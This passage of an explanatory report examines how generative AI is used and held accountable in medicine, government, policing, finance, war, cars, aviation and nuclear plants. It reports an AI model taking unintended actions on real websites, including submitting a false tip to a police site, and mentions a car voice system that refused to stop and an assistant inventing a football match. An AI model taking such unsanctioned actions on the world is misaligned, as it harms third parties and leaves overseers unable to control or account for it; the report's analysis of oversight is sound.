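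The test requires the same version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn it, investigators can read the old record but not repeat the case. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers change models after release and that their customers change the documents and instructions around them, so the system an inspector examined may have changed a week later. Logs may also be deleted before anyone makes a claim. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while the Product Liability Directive generally lets people claim for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and for up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have none to show a patient whose missed cancer was discovered two years later.

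Records are also of no use until somebody examines them. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It called the overall impact of the incidents minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

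Anthropic was running its own model, so it was clearly the one that had to answer. But for two months, the police did not know that its model had committed the act, so they could not question the company about it. A legal deadline might not have helped. The AI Act, for example, usually gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident, but only from when the company becomes aware of it. At the hospital, the tool could propose about 30 dangerous doses in two months.

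## Where generative models are used and where they are not

By December 2026, most organisations that used generative models in decisions with serious consequences had adopted some version of the second position, in which the model drafts or advises and a person signs. How much time and information that person has differs greatly between fields. A few projects plan to stop checking every decision.

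### Notes and advice in medicine

The most common medical uses are clerical. Some programs listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Others answer a doctor's questions from published evidence or help with billing codes and paperwork. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists these among the benefits available now, "when done well". MedTech Dive reports that companies concentrate on administrative tools because these aren't subject to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices.

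A clerical error can still hurt someone. If a drafted note leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the hospital's dosing tool will later use a record that doesn't list it.

Software that advises on treatment is closer to what the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from accepted medical information, such as the patient's symptoms and published guidelines. It must give its advice to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for that advice, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

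FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these conditions. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options does not meet them, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples recommends a specific antibiotic, which makes it easy to apply the guidance to variants of the hospital's tool:

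| What the tool does | Likely treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|
| Lists suitable antibiotics, with reasons, for a doctor to choose from | Not a device |
| Recommends the one appropriate antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device |
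| Advises in an emergency that leaves the doctor no time to check | Device |
| Advises the patient directly | Device |

The emergency row follows from the last of the four conditions, since a doctor who has no time to review the advice has to rely on it. The guidance gives examples of time-critical software but no time limit. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside the device rules, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

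This is a sensible place to draw a line, but the condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible, not whether doctors actually review the advice. A hospital that gives each doctor 58 seconds per dose defeats the condition's purpose without changing the software. Penda's clinicians had time to consider their alerts and still judged them badly.

It is also unclear where the FDA draws the line between note-taking and advice. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, which needn't meet the four conditions. But the new guidance includes a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation.

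### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. That seems to conflict with a June announcement by UpDoc, whose software helps people with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. UpDoc described its product as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

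The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc suggests how both statements could be true. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target blood glucose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and a cloud-based program calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and it requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic after any update the FDA approved in advance. Perhaps the FDA doesn't count the product as generative, because a language model doesn't determine the dose.

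This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, as long as the separation holds, but it doesn't prevent wrong inputs. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the program will apply the clinician's rule to the wrong number. The clearance relied on UpDoc's similarity to an earlier device, software documentation, and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. It involved no clinical study.

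Several companies have an FDA breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an authorisation. MedTech Dive lists tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another designation in late November, for software that also drafts radiology reports.

An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts companies from the normal requirement for approval while they collect data from real use, so some patients can use a generative system before it is authorised. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. General chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, although one study in MedTech Dive's report found that nearly a quarter of people who use language models had used one for their mental health. No clinician checks the advice in those conversations or is accountable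 for it.

The FDA has begun to consider rules for medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly not guidance, and the agency took comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's scheme, risk rises with how strongly the software directs the user or acts by itself, and with how much harm a wrong output could do.

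The paper also suggests assessing models somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with exams followed by supervision, because there are too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Companies that supply the underlying models could give the FDA confidential information about them, to help with a problem that device makers can't solve alone. More controversially, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is necessary in any case because rare errors may only show up in wide use, but accepting more uncertainty before sale would make the first patients bear more of the risk. Somebody would also have to collect reports of errors that doctors and patients often fail to notice.

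### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest towards letting a generative model make a medical decision. On 6 January 2026 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The patient answers questions online, and the system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The FDA's decision is odd because its own guidance treats software that advises patients as a device, and this system is meant to renew their drugs.

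The pilot has a narrow scope. It began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Later reports give 191, and one drug was removed, according to the state's slides. The system cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, says pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

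Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. They review every request for the first 250 patients, then a 10% sample, and then cases chosen at random. Checking a sample can show how often the system is wrong, but it can't stop most of the errors. If 30 of 1,000 renewals were unsafe, a 10% sample would include about three of them, and the other 27 or so would go to the pharmacy.

In August, after seven months, physicians were still reviewing every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months as percentages. For 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

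| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, the first physician wants more information, and a second accepts the renewal | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, and neither physician accepts it on the information available | 22 |
| AI refers the request, and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the request, and the physician thinks it overly cautious | 87 |

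Doctronic can therefore report that at least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not accepted, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had not asked about dizziness, a reviewer might have had no reason to suspect that the patient's blood pressure drug was too strong. The Nigerian study avoided this weakness by having doctors examine the patients.

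The physicians wanted more information about the 22 doubtful renewals and might have approved many of them after getting it, so the 22 are not a count of injuries. In a status report about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, though outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Doctronic itself analysed the disagreements reported by then between its system and the physicians, and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. The office also said there was no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

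With so few cases, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence that the system is safe. Suppose the AI recommended renewal in 180 of 250 requests and none of those renewals would have done serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.7%. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should at least show whether Doctronic's physicians judged their own system fairly.

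Doctors' organisations objected early. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, replying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it is not a reason to start the second. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

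The American College of Physicians makes the more substantial objection that a renewal is often harder than it looks. The doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, side effects or other drugs, and the request may be the only time anyone notices that the patient is getting worse. Doctronic replies that obstacles to getting prescriptions also harm people. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that not taking medication causes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year, and attributes about 30% of the problem to such obstacles. Even if both figures are right, they include people who can't afford their drugs, whom a quicker renewal wouldn't help much. The pilot could test the claim by measuring how many patients keep taking their medication, but the state has left most measures of benefit to later phases.

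Utah has dealt with accountability more explicitly than most. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system. Injured patients keep every legal remedy against it. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and explain how to complain. It must also send the state monthly reports, including any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The company must also cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division, although officials there are accountable for their own decision to waive the rules.

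In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello says that courts haven't settled who is liable because few people have brought claims. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended.

Utah has already expanded the programme by approving a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that there were four pilots by October and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. By comparison, Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which did so well on written cases, is still in a hospital study.

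### Government and policing

Officials use generative models mainly to read and summarise files. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in Britain, tested a tool that summarises interviews with applicants and another that searches its reports on their home countries. Its 2025 evaluation found that the summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. A caseworker still decides the claim, but may read only the summary, which could omit the reason the person fled, such as a threat against a relative.

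Benefits agencies have tried a similar division of work. In 2024, Nevada hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeals and drafts rulings for a human referee to review. Commercial legal tools did poorly on questions about unemployment benefits law, so the referee would need to check the law as well as the facts. A claimant can appeal a wrong ruling, but their rent may be due before the appeal is decided.

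Police forces use the models to draft reports from body-camera recordings. A 2025 California law requires officers to sign a statement that they have reviewed such a report, and requires departments to disclose the use of AI and keep the first draft. Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed.

The best-documented failure comes from England. In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa, after West Midlands Police advised that the match could lead to serious disorder. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, who had never played each other.

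Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he apologised to MPs and said the invented match came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He has since left the post.

The force had plenty of time to check the match, which anyone could have done in a minute. The police inspectorate's preliminary review, described in Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, found that officers had been affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. This differs from automation bias, because officers may have accepted the match more because it suited their case than because they trusted Copilot.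 A better model would have avoided this error but would not have made the officers look for evidence against the ban.

The case also shows how easily the accountable person can fail to give an accurate account. Parliament asked the right question, but Guildford's answer was false. If the force had recorded which passages of the report came from Copilot, Guildford could have checked before replying. The Jewish Chronicle reports that an ethics panel had already questioned the force about its use of AI, only weeks before the false match entered the report.

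### Finance

Banks mostly use generative models to help their staff find and summarise information. In 2023, for example, Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers a GPT-4 assistant that answers questions using the bank's research. The adviser decides what to tell the client and is accountable for that advice.

Lending decisions usually depend on statistical models that are not generative. American banks must manage the risks of these models under guidance that regulators first issued in 2011. Regulators expect a bank to test a model before use, have people who did not build it challenge it, and monitor its results. In April 2026 the regulators replaced the guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic models because these are new and changing quickly. Banks must still manage the risks of such models, but they have to decide for themselves how much proof is enough.

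An older law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is a greater obstacle to letting a language model decide on loans. It requires an American lender that refuses credit to be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. A language model will readily produce reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to the refusal. A lender could avoid this problem by using the model only to extract income and debts from documents and a fixed rule to score the applicant, much as UpDoc separates conversation from dosing. Europe's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, but the resulting duties do not yet apply.

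Trading is more like operating a fast machine than practising medicine, because an order can take effect in a fraction of a second. In 2012 a software fault at the American firm Knight Capital, which involved no generative model, sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. US rules require brokers to have automatic limits that block orders above set amounts before they reach the market. These runtime checks can cap how much a trading agent loses, but a trade within the limits can still be based on an invented news story. Because the limits apply whatever produced the order, regulators can permit generative models in trading without first determining how reliable they are.

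### War

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military uses Palantir's Maven system to combine intelligence and help choose targets. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Officially, people approve each target.

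More than 1,000 targets in a day is an average of at least one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. If 25 officers were on duty at any time, each target could have had about 36 minutes of one officer's time. With five officers, it could have had about seven. Whether the human approval was real depends on how many officers there were, how long they spent on each target, and whether they could see how old the information was.

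One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

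The strike and the deaths are established, but no public evidence shows that a generative model selected the school. There are at least three possibilities. An old database may have listed the building as a military site, in which case the same error could have happened without AI. A model may have summarised the file and left out its date or a warning. Or the system may have displayed the warning and an officer under pressure approved the target anyway. Each would leave different records, so the military could probably tell them apart if it has kept the model's inputs and outputs. Amodei's answer suggests that the developer can't, because its customer controls those records.

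This is a serious gap in accountability. The military is investigating itself, and the companies that supplied the system either deny fault or say they do not know. Iranian families have no practical way to question any of them.

Anthropic has refused to let customers use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In a statement in February 2026, shortly before the war, Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that today's models are not reliable enough and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said they also lack the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

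Amodei's reasons resemble Cummings's, but Cummings would also keep generative models from guiding a weapon's operator. Anthropic's policy permits a model to help choose targets if a person approves them, so it did not rule out the reported use in Iran. Minab is a reason to doubt that a person's approval is enough, whatever part Claude turns out to have played.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every attack. International law has no specific rule on these weapons yet. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting one, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text.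 The governments have not decided whether it will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a strict ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover systems like Maven.

### Cars, aircraft and power plants

Feakins and colleagues sort the uses of language models in cars by how close they are to the controls. Voice recognition for music and navigation is the furthest away and is already well established. Engineers also use the models to help list hazards before a car goes on the road. In trials, a model has explained an automated car's decisions as it drives, such as why it is turning. In the last group of proposals, the model turns a spoken request into a driving command. The system that refused to stop was one of these.

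Driverless-car companies are more interested in vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and could recognise unusual scenes that the car's other software has rarely processed. Waymo's 2024 paper on EMMA, a driving model based on Google's Gemini, described planning a route directly from camera images. It also reported that the model was slow and expensive to run, could handle only a few frames at once, and did not use the car's laser or radar sensors. In December 2025 Waymo described a different system, in which a model trained with Gemini helps the car interpret rare events, such as a burning vehicle ahead, while faster software processes the sensor data. Cummings's remark that self-driving cars contain no generative AI "at least for now" is therefore becoming outdated.

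Dividing the work this way avoids some of the delays that Feakins and colleagues measured, but it does not address their concern that a language model may not keep a consistent picture of the scene from one moment to the next. If the model identifies a fire in one frame and fog in the next, the car needs a rule for what to do. Feakins and colleagues also criticise safeguards that consist of telling the model in plain words how to behave, because these rely on the same model that might fail. The company that runs a driverless car is the obvious party to answer for a crash, but responsibility is harder to settle when a person is driving with a voice assistant.

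Aviation regulators are cautious about AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with one, and AI that acts with little or no supervision. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two, and only for systems that finish learning before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes starting with low-risk uses and learning from them. Neither document offers a way to certify a language model for flight control. A developer would first have to show that a dangerous failure would occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or that another system would make it harmless. An airline can still use a model to search maintenance manuals if a licensed engineer is accountable for the repair.

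Nuclear operators make the same distinction. At Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear power station, the owner, PG&E, uses Atomic Canyon's software to find documents in the plant's enormous archives. The software doesn't control the reactor. An engineer who finds the wrong procedure can notice before acting on it, though an outdated procedure that looked current would be dangerous. The guidance from CISA and its partners supports this distinction by advising against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

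### The pattern and its exceptions

| Domain | What the model generally does | What it may not do, or does not yet do | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical notes | Drafts the note | Sign it | The clinician |
| Medical advice | Recommends treatment to a professional | Escape device rules if the decision is urgent or the advice goes to patients | The clinician, the hospital and the maker |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Recommends renewals, which physicians review | Start drugs, change treatment or renew controlled substances | Doctronic and its reviewing physicians |
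| Courts | Drafts filings | Excuse a lawyer from checking citations | The lawyer who signs |
| Asylum and benefits | Summarises files and drafts rulings | Make the final decision | The official and the agency |
| Policing | Drafts reports and gathers information | No general bar on intelligence work | The officer and the chief constable |
| Credit | Summarises documents for staff | Refuse a loan without specific reasons | The lender |
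| Trading | Supports research and may propose orders | Exceed the broker's automatic limits | The broker and the trading firm |
| War | Helps analyse intelligence and choose targets | Under Anthropic's terms, attack with no person involved | The commander and the state, so far without public findings |
| Cars | Handles speech and helps interpret rare scenes | Reliably turn speech into steering | The carmaker or operator, and sometimes the driver |
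| Aircraft | Searches documents | Control the flight | The airline and the manufacturer |
| Nuclear plants | Searches documents | Run the reactor | The plant's operator |

Most of the table fits the rule that people use generative models where they can easily check the output and correct an error before it does harm. This is possible with notes and search results, but not with controlling a reactor or an aircraft. Renewing a familiar drug for 30 days is also easier to reverse than choosing a new one, which helps explain why Utah started with renewals.

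War is the main exception. A strike is irreversible and its target is hard to verify, yet the military reportedly used a language model at a pace that left little time for checking. West Midlands Police is a different kind of exception, because its error was easy to check and nobody checked it. Limbic's telephone therapy and general chatbots don't fit the rule well either, because bad advice can permanently harm a depressed person and no clinician has to be listening.

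Commercial pressure explains some of this. Medical companies have moved into note-taking because it is profitable and lightly regulated, and Doctronic went to Utah because the state was willing to waive its rules. But airlines and nuclear operators are under commercial pressure too, and they have held back. The difference between them and the exceptions seems to be that they must satisfy an outside regulator before changing a safety-critical system. The US military approves its own systems, and no one had to approve a police officer's use of Copilot. American carmakers certify their own cars, which may be one reason generative models have come closer to controlling cars than aircraft.
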